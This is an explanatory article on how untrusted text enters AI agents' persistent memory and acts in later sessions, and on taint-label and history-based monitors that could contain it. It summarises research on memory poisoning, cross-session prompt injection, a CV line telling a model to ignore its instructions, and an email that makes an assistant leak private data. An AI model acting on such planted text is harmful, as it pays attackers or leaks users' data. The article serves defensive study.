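# Persistent memory in AI agents: how untrusted content and past events carry over between sessions

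## Agent memory, taint and the question of what a read counts as

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by operating other software, such as reading a mailbox, searching the web, editing files or paying a bill. Many agents now also have persistent memory, which is a set of notes on what they have seen and done that they consult in later runs. Memory spares users from repeating themselves, but it also lets text from an untrusted source, such as an email from a stranger, affect what the agent does weeks after the agent read it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing defences against such text work within a single run. Researchers have not settled how a security rule should treat what an agent remembers.

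The language model in an agent only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of connecting it to the world. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as "send an email", and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with either ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of the tools. The surrounding application decides whether to run the tool. If the application runs the tool, it appends the result to the conversation history and passes the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

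A session is one continuous run of this loop with its own context. When the session ends, the application discards the context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its hosted agents, warns developers that nothing the agent built up survives unless they attach a store for it. Long-term memory is anything the agent can write in one session and read in a later one. A memory entry is one stored unit, such as a fact, a chunk of text or a line in a file. Lin and colleagues note that a very large context window does not give a model long-term memory, because the window's contents do not carry over to the next session by themselves.

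### Why prompt injection works

Programmers work with the conversation history as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's requests, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for the results of tool calls. Before each query, the application turns this list into a single string, so the developer's instructions and the body of a stranger's email both reach the model as a sequence of tokens (short fragments of text).

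Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in content that the agent will read, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The attack resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection almost completely, because a database engine handles commands and data differently and a properly written query keeps them apart. A language model has no such division, since it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and David C concludes that the flaw may never have a complete fix.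 David C therefore advises using ordinary code outside the model to limit what the system can do once it has read something untrustworthy.

Developers mark the role of each message with tags, and they train models to give tool results less authority than user requests. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these tags work. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, so the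 style of the text outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers showed the least confusion about the source to 70% where they showed the most.

Success rates vary widely with the model and the attack. In another of their tests, plain injected commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, while commands accompanied by forged reasoning worked 56–70% of the time. For memory, the mechanism matters more than these rates. If a model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds, a tag reading "this note came from outside" is useful evidence for the model but a poor way to enforce a security rule.

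### Forms of long-term memory

The simplest form of memory is an explicit list. ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates to April 2024, kept short statements about the user and added one when it detected a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip in July. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) reproduced this design in a simulated email assistant to test attacks on memory. The assistant has a tool for updating the list and is told to use it when the user says "remember", "store" or "save". At every turn, the application copies the full list into the system prompt. Users can read such a list and delete entries.

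Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, works by extracting facts. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, set out the procedure:

1. When a new pair of messages arrives, typically a user's message and the reply, the system gives it to a language model along with a summary of the conversation and the ten or so messages before it.
2. The model picks out candidate facts worth keeping.
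3. For each candidate, the system finds the ten most similar facts already in the database.
4. The model then chooses one of four operations: add the candidate as a new entry, update an existing entry with it, delete an entry that it contradicts, or do nothing.

Later, the application looks up the stored facts closest to the user's current message and places them in the context. No human has to approve any step. The update operation also affects security because it can merge material from different days and sources into one sentence. For example, "The user is vegetarian" can become "the user is vegetarian and avoids dairy", and a reader can't tell from the wording that the two facts arrived separately.

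Another approach stores past conversations verbatim and retrieves chunks of them. In the version that Das and colleagues tested, the application splits the record of each conversation into 512-character pieces and converts each piece into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. At each turn, it adds the eight pieces nearest to the user's current message to the model's context. If the record includes text the agent quoted from an attacker's email, the attacker's exact words can re-enter the context in a later conversation.

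Coding agents tend to use notes files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes two kinds. The user writes CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions. The agent writes MEMORY.md, an index of its own notes with one line per entry, and keeps the detail in separate topic files. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation. The agent opens a topic file only when it needs one, with the same tool it uses to read any other file.

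These categories are hard to separate in current products. Since 2025, a background process in ChatGPT has built a picture of the user from many past conversations, and the version OpenAI released in June 2026 keeps that picture up to date. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the process can also draw on files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT can show the sources behind a personalised answer, but according to the same page, it may omit some of what shaped the answer.

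These designs differ in two ways that matter for any security rule. The first is how text gets written to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct write, in which an explicit command determines what the agent stores, from an inferred write, in which the model judges what is worth keeping. A saved list can work largely by direct writes, whereas Mem0 and background synthesis depend on inference, so they may store a piece of text without anyone having decided to keep it.

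The other concerns reading. When Claude Code's agent opens a topic file, it makes a tool call, which a security program can detect and block. When an application pastes a list or a set of retrieved facts into the prompt, the agent makes no call, so a program that monitors only tool calls will miss the read. The entry may also land in a more trusted position than the original did. An email arrives as a tool result, but in the assistant that Das and colleagues built, the remembered version of it goes into the system prompt. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way of tracking where an entry came from and that agents treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge. Anthropic gives developers a similar warning about its memory stores and recommends read-only access for any store that the agent does not need to change.

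### Taint, labels and the monitor

Information-flow control, a long-standing method in computer security, can limit the damage without relying on the model to recognise an attack. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the method to a command shell for agents and describes it in three steps: labelling the inputs, propagating the labels as the agent uses the data, and checking each tool call against a policy before it runs.

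A label records how trustworthy or how secret a piece of data is, and a whole session can have one too. The simplest trust label is taint, which marks anything that untrusted content may have influenced. Taint records only exposure, so a tainted email may be harmless. A source is a tool that can bring in untrusted content, and a sink is a tool whose use can cause harm. In the email assistant of Das and colleagues, the tools that read and search the inbox are sources, and the tools that send, reply and forward are sinks. A web search can be both, because it returns text that anyone could have written and its query may leak information. The monitor is the program outside the model that keeps the labels and allows or blocks tool calls.

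The usual ordering for trust has two levels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, written T ⊑ U. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and *Flowsh* both adopt it. Untrusted sits on top because the ordering follows the direction in which data may move. Trusted data can go anywhere that untrusted data can go, but untrusted data may not pass for trusted. When the agent combines data, the result takes the higher of the labels involved, which is the least trusted one. The symbol for this operation, the join, is ⊔:

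T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A session that contains messages m₁ to mₙ therefore has the label ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ), and a single untrusted message makes it U. In the basic design of Costa and colleagues, everything the model produces from that history takes the same label, including its tool calls. They concede that this is conservative. Nobody can yet trace precisely which parts of a prompt influenced which parts of a model's answer, so the monitor treats every part of the answer as influenced by the whole prompt. The policy allows a tool call with consequences only if its label is T. Secrecy labels work similarly. Combined data takes the most secret label, and the labels are used to keep private data from reaching people who may not see it.

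Within one session, this scheme lets a program check whether an agent follows a general principle, which David C takes from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The principle is that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. For example, a stranger may not spend the user's money, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either. The principle doesn't specify how long the restriction lasts. During a session, a U label never changes back to T unless someone deliberately approves the data, but the next session starts with an empty history and a T label.

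### The invoice

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, illustrate the difficulty with an agent that handles bills. On Monday the user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details for later. An attacker has tampered with the invoice so that it lists the attacker's bank account for payment. The agent saves a note. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

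The invoice in Girrens and Wang's example contains a malicious instruction, but they stress that the attack would work with the account number alone. The agent could follow the user's wishes at every step, in the right order, and still send the money to the wrong person. A model that ignored every instruction hidden in a document would still be vulnerable.

On Monday, the user's request is trusted and the invoice is not, so the session's label is T ⊔ U = U, and the monitor would block the payment if the agent attempted it then. Tuesday's session starts clean. The user's message is trusted, and the only other relevant item in the context is the note. The session's label is therefore T ⊔ ℓ(note), and whether the payment goes through depends entirely on how the monitor labels the note. The design of Costa and colleagues labels system messages as trusted by default, which is reasonable when the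 developer wrote them. But if an application pastes memory into the system prompt and keeps this default, the note is labelled T and the attacker gets paid. If the note is labelled U, the monitor blocks a payment that the user has just explicitly requested.

No single session contains the whole attack. The untrusted text came in on Monday and the harmful act happens on Tuesday, and Lin and colleagues observe that in such cases a check confined to one turn cannot cover both events. The gap can be much longer than a day. Das and colleagues planted instructions with one email, and those instructions still worked after 100 harmless sessions.

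Does reading the note on Tuesday count as reading Monday's invoice? The case for yes seems clear if the note repeats the account number. It is less clear if the note says only that an Acme invoice is due on Friday, and less clear still for a separate note, written in the same Monday session, that the user likes reports as PDFs. A rule has to cover all of these cases, usually without relying on what the notes mean.

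Loading any note from a tainted session could always count as a read, tainting Tuesday's session just as the invoice would. It could instead count only if the note derives from the invoice, meaning that the invoice influenced what the note says. The effect could also depend on the note's origin, so that text that began with a supplier keeps a supplier's authority however often the agent rewrites it. Or loading a note could count only if the stored text reaches the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. Girrens and Wang's own system uses this rule for attacks on planning. Finally, one could hold that loading a note never counts and that the defence should screen what the note contains.

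## How untrusted text enters memory and acts in a later session

An attack through memory must succeed at three steps. The agent must store the attacker's content, or something derived from it. That entry must return to the model's context in a later session, and the model must then act on it. In the Acme example, the agent notes the account number on Monday, reads the note on Tuesday and makes the payment. A failure at any step ends the attack, so Das and colleagues group defences by the step they block.

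Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call this kind of attack cross-session stored prompt injection. They divide it into four stages: injection, when the attacker's text first reaches the agent, followed by persistence, incorporation into a later context, and activation. They calculate overall success as a product:

overall success = share of attempts written × share of written entries that return × share of returned entries acted on

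These shares come from 486 test cases, each built around an agent with a memory, a folder of files, and tools for shopping, travel or finance. In each case, the agent received a malicious request, the session ended, the conversation was discarded, and a new session opened with a harmless request. Across five models, 77.4% of attempts left the attacker's content in storage, 86.3% of the stored content returned to a later context, and 64.6% of the returned content achieved the attacker's aim. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded.

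Models failed at different points. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored the content in only 37.0% of attempts but acted on it every time it returned. Llama-3.1-8B stored it in 96.3% of attempts and acted on it 39.6% of the times it returned. A defence against bad writes would help Llama much more than GLM, although the two models' overall rates were close, at 28.4% and 34.6%.

### Writing to memory

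Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which text reaches long-term memory:

1. Explicit instruction. A web page or document tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what it was told.
2. Standing policy. The system prompt tells the agent to keep relevant information, and the model decides whether what it has just read qualifies. The attacker's text needs no command, only the appearance of a useful fact.
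3. Compaction. When the context fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses the conversation into notes. An attacker can repeat a claim to make it look important, or pad a document so that compaction happens while the claim is still in the context.
4. Experience turned into procedure. After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable skill, including any step that an attacker slipped in. Some agents revise a skill after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, so the bad step becomes more firmly established.

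Explicit instructions produce direct writes, and the other three channels produce inferred ones. Dash and colleagues also list nine weaknesses that make the channels exploitable. Some are in the model, such as its inability to track which source a statement came from, and some are in vague prompts. Others are in the software, which typically stores whatever the model decides to store without checking it first.

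They tested six types of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using a benchmark of 3,240 cases. They report an average attack success rate of 50.46%, counting an attack as successful if a language model judge finds the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, in the agent's memory afterwards. This rate doesn't measure harmful actions. For the cases in which the write succeeded, they also opened a new session, made a related request and checked whether the agent's response reflected the planted instruction. It did in 41.05% of these cases on average. They call this figure the Retrieval Success Rate (RSR), although it measures the instruction's influence on the response.

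Both averages combine two very different agents. OpenClaw stored the instruction in 34.25% of attempts and had an RSR of 17.40%. HERMES stored it in 66.67% and had an RSR of 64.70%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging over the types gives complete success in about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep and compacts its memory more readily. It stored 64.50% of false facts written to look like ordinary reference material, against 8.33% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues simplified the email, Slack and web cases in a way that affects these rates. They placed the attacker's text beside the user's request, labelled as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool.

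The attacker's wording matters as much as the agent's design. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make an assistant save a false statement about its user. They used one language model to propose reusable templates for the text and another to criticise the failures. With the best template, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of 500 attempts. A simpler attack from earlier work, which presented the statement as part of a user review, worked in 4.2% of the same cases.

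The 99.8% figure is for statements about the user's preferences, beliefs or character, in a set-up where the model writes its own memory. On 200 statements meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5's rate was 91.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of statements about the user and 6.5% of those about tools, and it was more likely than the other models to refuse openly. The attack also worked in 24 of 25 trials on each of the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, but Pulipaka and colleagues drew those trials from attacks that had already succeeded in their tests.

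Another arrangement, modelled on Mem0, used a separate model, the memory manager, to decide what to save. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false statement could reach memory only if it appeared in the reply. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%, which is still high for a manager that never received the attacker's text. This is a simple case of laundering. The memory entry derives from the document, but a monitor can detect this only if it carries the document's label over to the reply and then to the entry.

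A write can fail because the model refuses, which accounted for 71.3% of the failed writes in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Developers can also narrow the policy on what the agent may keep, or check each entry before storing it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, put together 1,227 cases to find out what such checks miss. Their cases fall into three levels:

- A single record contains the whole false claim, for example that a company's software now runs on a new server, which in fact belongs to the attacker.
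- The attacker spreads the claim over several records that look harmless separately. One record mentions a second server, another mentions that it is faster, and a third gives its address.
- A record has no effect until some ordinary occasion, such as preparing the monthly report, makes it relevant.

Without defences, ten models gave the response the attacker wanted in 62.55% of cases on average. The rate was 45.37% for single records, 51.73% for split claims and 76.72% for dormant ones. A consistency check on each record before storage cut the rate to 4.77% for single records, but only to 22.54% for split claims and 27.80% for dormant ones. The check examines one record at a time, before anyone knows which other records will appear beside it or what the user will be doing. A check strict enough to reject the fragments of a split claim would also reject many ordinary facts.

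Gao and colleagues found higher rates when the false record came from a tool result or a message from another agent than when it came from user input. A rule based on where content came from therefore targets the routes where these agents were weakest.

### Returning to context

A stored entry has no effect until it returns to the model's context. Xie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of storage: the agent's own memory, files in its workspace, and records kept by connected tools and applications. Content can return from them automatically, through a search, or because the agent opens a file or calls a tool. In their tests, content that the application loaded automatically returned every time, while content that depended on a search returned about half the time. In 79.4% of the cases where it failed to return, the agent never ran a search. This difference helps explain the results of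 Dash and colleagues, because HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to call a search tool.

Whether a search returns a planted memory also depends on the topic of the user's request. Pulipaka and colleagues mixed planted memories with harmless ones and had a separate model choose which to show the assistant. The model selected 90–98% of the planted memories when the user's new request was on a related subject, and 3–18% when it was not. An attacker can improve the odds by wording the false memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask. The attacker has to guess the user's interests but doesn't need access to the stored memories.

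*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) compared five memory systems by adding attacker text to one tool result in an agent's first session and following it through later tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. In 93 runs, four of the systems retained some form of the text at least 97% of the time. Mem0 retained it 60.75% of the time, perhaps because the model that extracts facts for it leaves some material out.

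The systems differed much more in what they retrieved. A-MEM, which searches notes on past sessions, returned the attacker's content in 89.84% of later sessions. Graphiti, which organises memory as a network of people, things and the relations between them, returned it in 33.43%. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short statements of relations that did not include it. A tainted entry can therefore be stored and never reach the model, so a rule that taints every session with access to the store would restrict many sessions needlessly.

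Other memories also take up space. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attacker's content returned less often in every system. In Letta, which keeps a core set of memories in context and the rest in an archive, the rate fell from 55.66% to 7.94% and the attack stopped working. In Memora, which links extracted facts to the original episodes, the attack influenced only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs had at least one affected task. A low rate per task can still mean a high chance of harm for someone who uses an agent every day.

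### Acting on the entry

The model may not act on an entry that returns. With Yang and colleagues' original attack text, GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted in slightly under a quarter of the sessions where the text returned, and in 13.93% of such sessions with Mem0. The researchers then used another model to rewrite the text for each memory system, which raised the rate to 64.06% for Letta and 47.13% for A-MEM. The share of sessions in which the text returned rose by about seven percentage points for Letta and barely changed for A-MEM, so much of the gain came from making the text more persuasive to the model.

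Pulipaka and colleagues report higher figures. When the false memory was already in the model's context and the user's task was related to it, their agents took the action the attacker intended in 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of evaluations. On unrelated tasks, the range was 6–17%. (The paper's introduction describes the 60–89% range as a retrieval rate, which its own results table contradicts.) The full attack, in which the false memory must be written, retrieved and acted on, succeeded 3–66% of the time on related tasks, depending on the model. The paper's success rates therefore range from 3% to 99.8%, depending on the step and the model.

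Success also depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Xie and colleagues found that attempts to plant a false fact succeeded from start to finish 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. When returned content had no effect, the most common reason was that the model kept to its existing criteria for choosing. A false fact, such as the account number on the Acme invoice, does not change those criteria.

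When an agent acts on a memory entry, it can also create new ones. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the agent saved a record of each session, and some of these records contained the attacker's content. With A-MEM, in about 40% of the later sessions where the content returned, it came at least partly from entries written after the original attack. The figure rose to about 63% after the researchers strengthened the attack text. They had removed retrieved memories from the saved records, so the content must have spread through the agent's own actions and replies. A new entry can therefore derive from untrusted text even if the agent read no email or web page in the session that produced it. A monitor that taints a session only when the agent calls a source tool will label such an entry as trusted.

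At this last step, a monitor can block the tool call regardless of the model's output, so the defender no longer has to rely on the model's judgement. The strictest defence that Das and colleagues tested works this way.

### One email, a hundred sessions later

Das and colleagues tested the whole sequence on their simulated email assistant. The attacker sends the user one email. When the assistant reads the inbox at the user's request, the attacker's text enters its memory. Nothing visible happens until the user mentions something private about finance, health, law, tax or identity documents. The assistant then emails the details to the attacker. An attempt counts as successful only if that email contains all the personal information in the user's message.

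The attacker can't directly alter the memory or the user's messages but knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory, and can test attacks on a copy of the assistant. Das and colleagues automated this testing with a program that generated variants of the email for each topic and type of memory, tried them on the assistant and kept improving the best ones for up to 40 rounds. They then tested the best email on four cases the program had not used, three times each. With five topics, each figure is based on 60 runs.

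Three of the memory types are the explicit list, Mem0 and the searchable store of conversation chunks. In the fourth, the application carries recent conversation text forward from session to session and drops the oldest when it runs out of room. After 100 harmless sessions, and with no defence in place, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
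| Explicit list | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Retrieved conversation chunks | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversation text | 100% | 60% |

GPT-5-mini was safest with the explicit list, which stores text only when the assistant calls the memory tool. The other three types store text without such a call. No type of memory was safest for both models. Das and colleagues also sent the emails tuned for GPT-5-mini to the larger GPT-5. These emails succeeded in 70% of runs with conversation chunks, 35% with recent conversation text, 5% with the explicit list and 0% with Mem0. They expect that emails tuned for GPT-5 would succeed more often, but such tuning was too expensive to try.

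For Gemini, the success rate was already high when the private message came straight after the poisoned email. It didn't decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions rose to 100, but it fluctuated. To find out why, Das and colleagues ran 20 trials, shuffling the order of the 100 harmless sessions. The success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for conversation chunks and 33 for recent conversation text. The standard deviation of a rate between 0% and 100% can hardly exceed 50 points, so with conversation chunks the attack must have come close to always working or never working, depending on the order. With recent conversation text, it worked every time in 14 of the 20 trials and much less often in the others.

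Das and colleagues attribute the variation to the order of the sessions, not to general randomness in the model's answers. An attack with an 85% success rate may therefore be almost certain to work with some users' histories, while other histories may protect the user. Neither the user nor the attacker can easily tell which kind of history the user has. For the same reason, a few successful tests with one history are weak evidence of how safe a memory system is.

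### When the attacker is another user

All of this assumes an honest user and an outside attacker. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker needs only the access that any user has. The agent stores past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them, and it consults similar records when it receives a new question. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions about a chosen subject, such as a particular patient, and adds remarks that lead the agent to look up a different patient's data. The attacker then repeats the questions with shorter and shorter remarks. Because the agent imitates its own stored answers, it keeps making the substitution after the remarks are gone. The memory now holds normal questions paired with bad reasoning, which the agent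 can use when someone else asks about that patient.

Dong and colleagues tried this attack on agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They counted an injection as successful if the agent produced the intended bad reasoning for the attacker's own question, which happened 98.2% of the time. The agent then produced such reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' questions. With one set of patient records, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless questions from other users rose from 25 to 100. In the two other settings tested, it stayed above 80%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeats the attack with a handful of correct records about the victim already in memory. The success rate on GPT-4o-mini then ranged from 6% to 38% and was highest when the agent retrieved the most records.

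Success rates are a poor basis for ranking these attacks because the researchers give their attackers different powers. *InjecMEM* (2026) notes that the older AgentPoison attack edits the memory store directly, MINJA needs a series of interactions, and InjecMEM's own attack needs only one. An attacker who can edit the store has completed the write step before the test begins, so the reported rate covers only the remaining steps. MINJA's attacker can't edit the store but can question the victim's agent many times. The attacker in Das and colleagues' tests has no contact with the victim's agent beyond a single email. A 60% success rate from one email may be more alarming than 77% from an account on a shared system, but it may be less alarming if the shared system holds medical records.

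Shared memory also undermines the usual way of assigning labels. Costa and colleagues' reasoning about tool results and documents does not help against MINJA, because the attacker's text arrives as a user's message. If the monitor treats every user's message as trusted, it will label the attacker's records T and let them guide the agent's work for everyone else. On a shared system, the label has to identify the user who wrote the entry, and the monitor has to check whether that user may influence what the agent does for the current user.

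## How memory lengthens the history a rule must consider

The rule "do not send email after reading untrusted text" allows an agent to read untrusted text and to send email, but not in that order. To apply such a rule, a monitor has to keep some record of the agent's past actions, and the rule fails if that record doesn't go back as far as the agent's own memory.

### Rules as small machines

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gave a general account of rules of this kind. It covers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy, without knowing what it will do next or might have done instead. Any policy that such a mechanism can enforce can take the form of a security automaton, which has four parts:

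- a set of states
- one or more initial states
- a set of inputs, which stand for the steps the program can take
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each state and input

If the function gives no next state, the mechanism blocks the step. Schneider's own example forbids sending a message after reading a file. With untrusted reads in place of file reads, the automaton looks like this:

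| State | Untrusted read | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (initial) | Go to tainted | Stay clean | Stay clean |
| Tainted | Stay tainted | Blocked | Stay tainted |

The two states correspond to the session labels T and U.

The automaton works only if it receives every relevant event. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. Reads can be hidden too, as when an application pastes memory into the prompt. The program must also be unable to change the automaton's state, so a developer can't keep the taint mark in a notes file that the agent can edit.

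Even a perfect automaton enforces a stricter rule than the developer wants. Whether the Acme invoice influenced the payment depends on what the agent would have done with a different invoice, and a monitor can only record what happened. Schneider concludes that such monitors can prevent unwanted influence only by enforcing a stronger policy, which may also forbid some harmless runs.

Each time the program starts, a new automaton is created in its initial state. For an agent, the result depends on what counts as the program. If each session counts as a program, and the forbidden step is a payment instead of an email, Tuesday's automaton has no record of Monday's events. It therefore allows the Acme payment, even though the agent has loaded Monday's note. A single automaton that processed the same events in the same order across both days would have blocked the payment.

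Resetting the automaton between sessions is correct for an agent with no long-term memory or other lasting storage, because the end of the session destroys everything the untrusted text influenced. If the agent has memory, the reset erases the monitor's record that the agent read the text but leaves the agent's notes, which the text may have influenced.

### Code that has already returned

Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, found a similar gap in the security systems of Java and Microsoft's .NET. Programs on these platforms mix code from different origins, such as a trusted application and a plug-in from the web, and each piece of code has fixed permissions. When a program attempts a sensitive operation, the platform checks the call stack, which lists the functions that have started but not finished. It allows the operation only if all the code on the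 stack has permission. This check, called stack inspection, stops an untrusted plug-in from getting a trusted library to delete a file on its behalf.

Stack inspection fails when untrusted code influences an action but finishes running before the action occurs. In one of Abadi and Fournet's examples, a trusted program asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the path of a password file. By the time of the deletion, only trusted code remains on the stack, so the platform allows it even though the plug-in chose the file. Similarly, when an agent acts on a note from an earlier session, the current session's log does not show what led to that note.

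Abadi and Fournet proposed keeping a running set of current rights, R. Whenever a piece of code c runs, the platform updates the set:

R ← R ∩ S(c)

Here S(c) is the fixed set of permissions for c. Rights that the program loses by running the plug-in stay lost after the plug-in returns, so the deletion fails. A single variable holds everything the check requires, so the platform doesn't need a full record of the past. Each new thread inherits its parent's current rights, and when two threads join, the platform keeps only the rights that both have. For memory that threads share and can change, Abadi and Fournet advise only caution. An agent's long-term memory is of this kind, but shared between sessions instead of threads.

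Trusted code can restore lost rights through an explicit operation called Accept, which it should use only after checking what the untrusted code did. Because the operation is explicit, auditors know where to look when something goes wrong. Abadi and Fournet point out that a programmer could reproduce the behaviour of stack inspection by putting an Accept around every call to less trusted code. A monitor that clears its label at the end of every session has much the same effect, but without any prior check.

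Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) describe the history-based approach as safe but liable to block properly authorised code. Abadi and Fournet themselves call it an approximation, since it tracks which code has run but not which data depends on which. A program therefore loses as many rights after running a harmless plug-in as after running a malicious one with the same permissions.

### The effective window

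The history window of a rule is the set of past events that it takes into account. For an agent with memory, a session's own events are too few, and every event since the agent was installed may be far too many. A definition that falls between the two is useful for exposition, although it is not an established one. The effective window of a session consists of its own events, plus the effective window of each session that wrote an entry it has read, up to the moment of writing. In symbols:

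W(s, t) = E(s, t) ∪ W(s₁, t₁) ∪ … ∪ W(sₖ, tₖ)

E(s, t) stands for the events of session s up to time t. By then the session has read k entries, and session sᵢ wrote the i-th of them at time tᵢ. An agent can only read what it has already written, so each step of the definition goes further back in time and the process must end. Automatic loading counts as reading, and updating an entry counts as reading the old version and writing a new one.

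A chain of three sessions shows why the definition has to be recursive:

| Session | Events in its own log | Added by the effective window |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The user asks for the Acme invoice. The agent reads it and saves note A with the account number. | Nothing |
| Tuesday | The user asks for a list of bills due. The agent reads note A and saves the list as note B. | Monday's events up to the saving of note A |
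| Friday | The user says to pay the bills on the list. The agent reads note B and pays. | Tuesday's events up to the saving of note B, and Monday's up to the saving of note A |

Friday's log contains a request from the user, a lookup in the agent's own notes and a payment. A monitor that also checks the previous session, Tuesday's, finds no call to a source tool there either. Only Monday's log contains the untrusted read. A monitor that looks back a fixed number of sessions will miss the read if the chain spans more sessions than that. Such chains can form without further effort by the attacker, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

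A note's window also depends on when the agent writes it, because the window ends at that moment. Suppose that on Monday, before mentioning the invoice, the user had asked for reports as PDFs and the agent had noted this at once. That note's window would end before the invoice arrived, so a session that read only this note would stay clean. If the agent had saved the same words five minutes after reading the invoice, the window would include it. An agent that writes all its notes at the end of a session therefore gives every note the widest possible window. Loading the whole memory into every prompt has a similar effect, because one untrusted read soon falls within the window of every later session.

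The effective window contains everything that could have influenced a session through memory, whether or not it did, but it is only as complete as the list of things that count as entries. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, notes that a database row, a file in a shared folder or a queue of scheduled jobs can carry an attack from one session to another, often with no link between the stored value and the prompt that produced it. All of these therefore have to count as entries. Azarafrooz also lists human reviewers, whose impressions build up from one case to the next, but no monitor can label these impressions.

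### What a label has to carry

A monitor doesn't have to store or replay whole windows. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, treats the state of a security automaton as the information that a monitor must keep between decisions. For many rules, the monitor can save this state with each entry when the agent writes it, and combine it with the session's own state when the agent reads the entry. For the taint rule, one bit is enough:

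Note A: U
Tuesday's session: T ⊔ U = U, so note B is also U
Friday's session: T ⊔ U = U, so the monitor blocks the payment

The monitor reaches the right answer on Friday without consulting Monday's log.

This resembles Biba's low-water-mark policy, one of the older rules that Fong analyses. A user or program that reads something less trustworthy than itself drops to the lower level and can then write only to objects at or below that level. Applied strictly, the policy would stop Monday's session from writing to a trusted memory store at all. If each entry has its own label, the agent can save the note and the monitor can label the note untrusted.

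Other rules need more than one bit. Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy, published in 1989, is meant to keep a consultant from advising a company while holding inside knowledge of a competitor. As Fong states it, the consultant may open a company's file if they have already opened a file of the same company, or if none of the files they have opened belongs to a company in the same conflict-of-interest class. If an agent works for two rival banks and an oil company, the monitor can't determine from a bit meaning "has read client data" whether the second bank's files are off limits. Each entry has to carry the set of clients in its window, and a session that reads several entries takes the union of their sets. A session that has loaded a note about the first bank may then load one about the oil company, but not one about the second bank. The monitor must therefore be able to refuse memory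 reads as well as tool calls.

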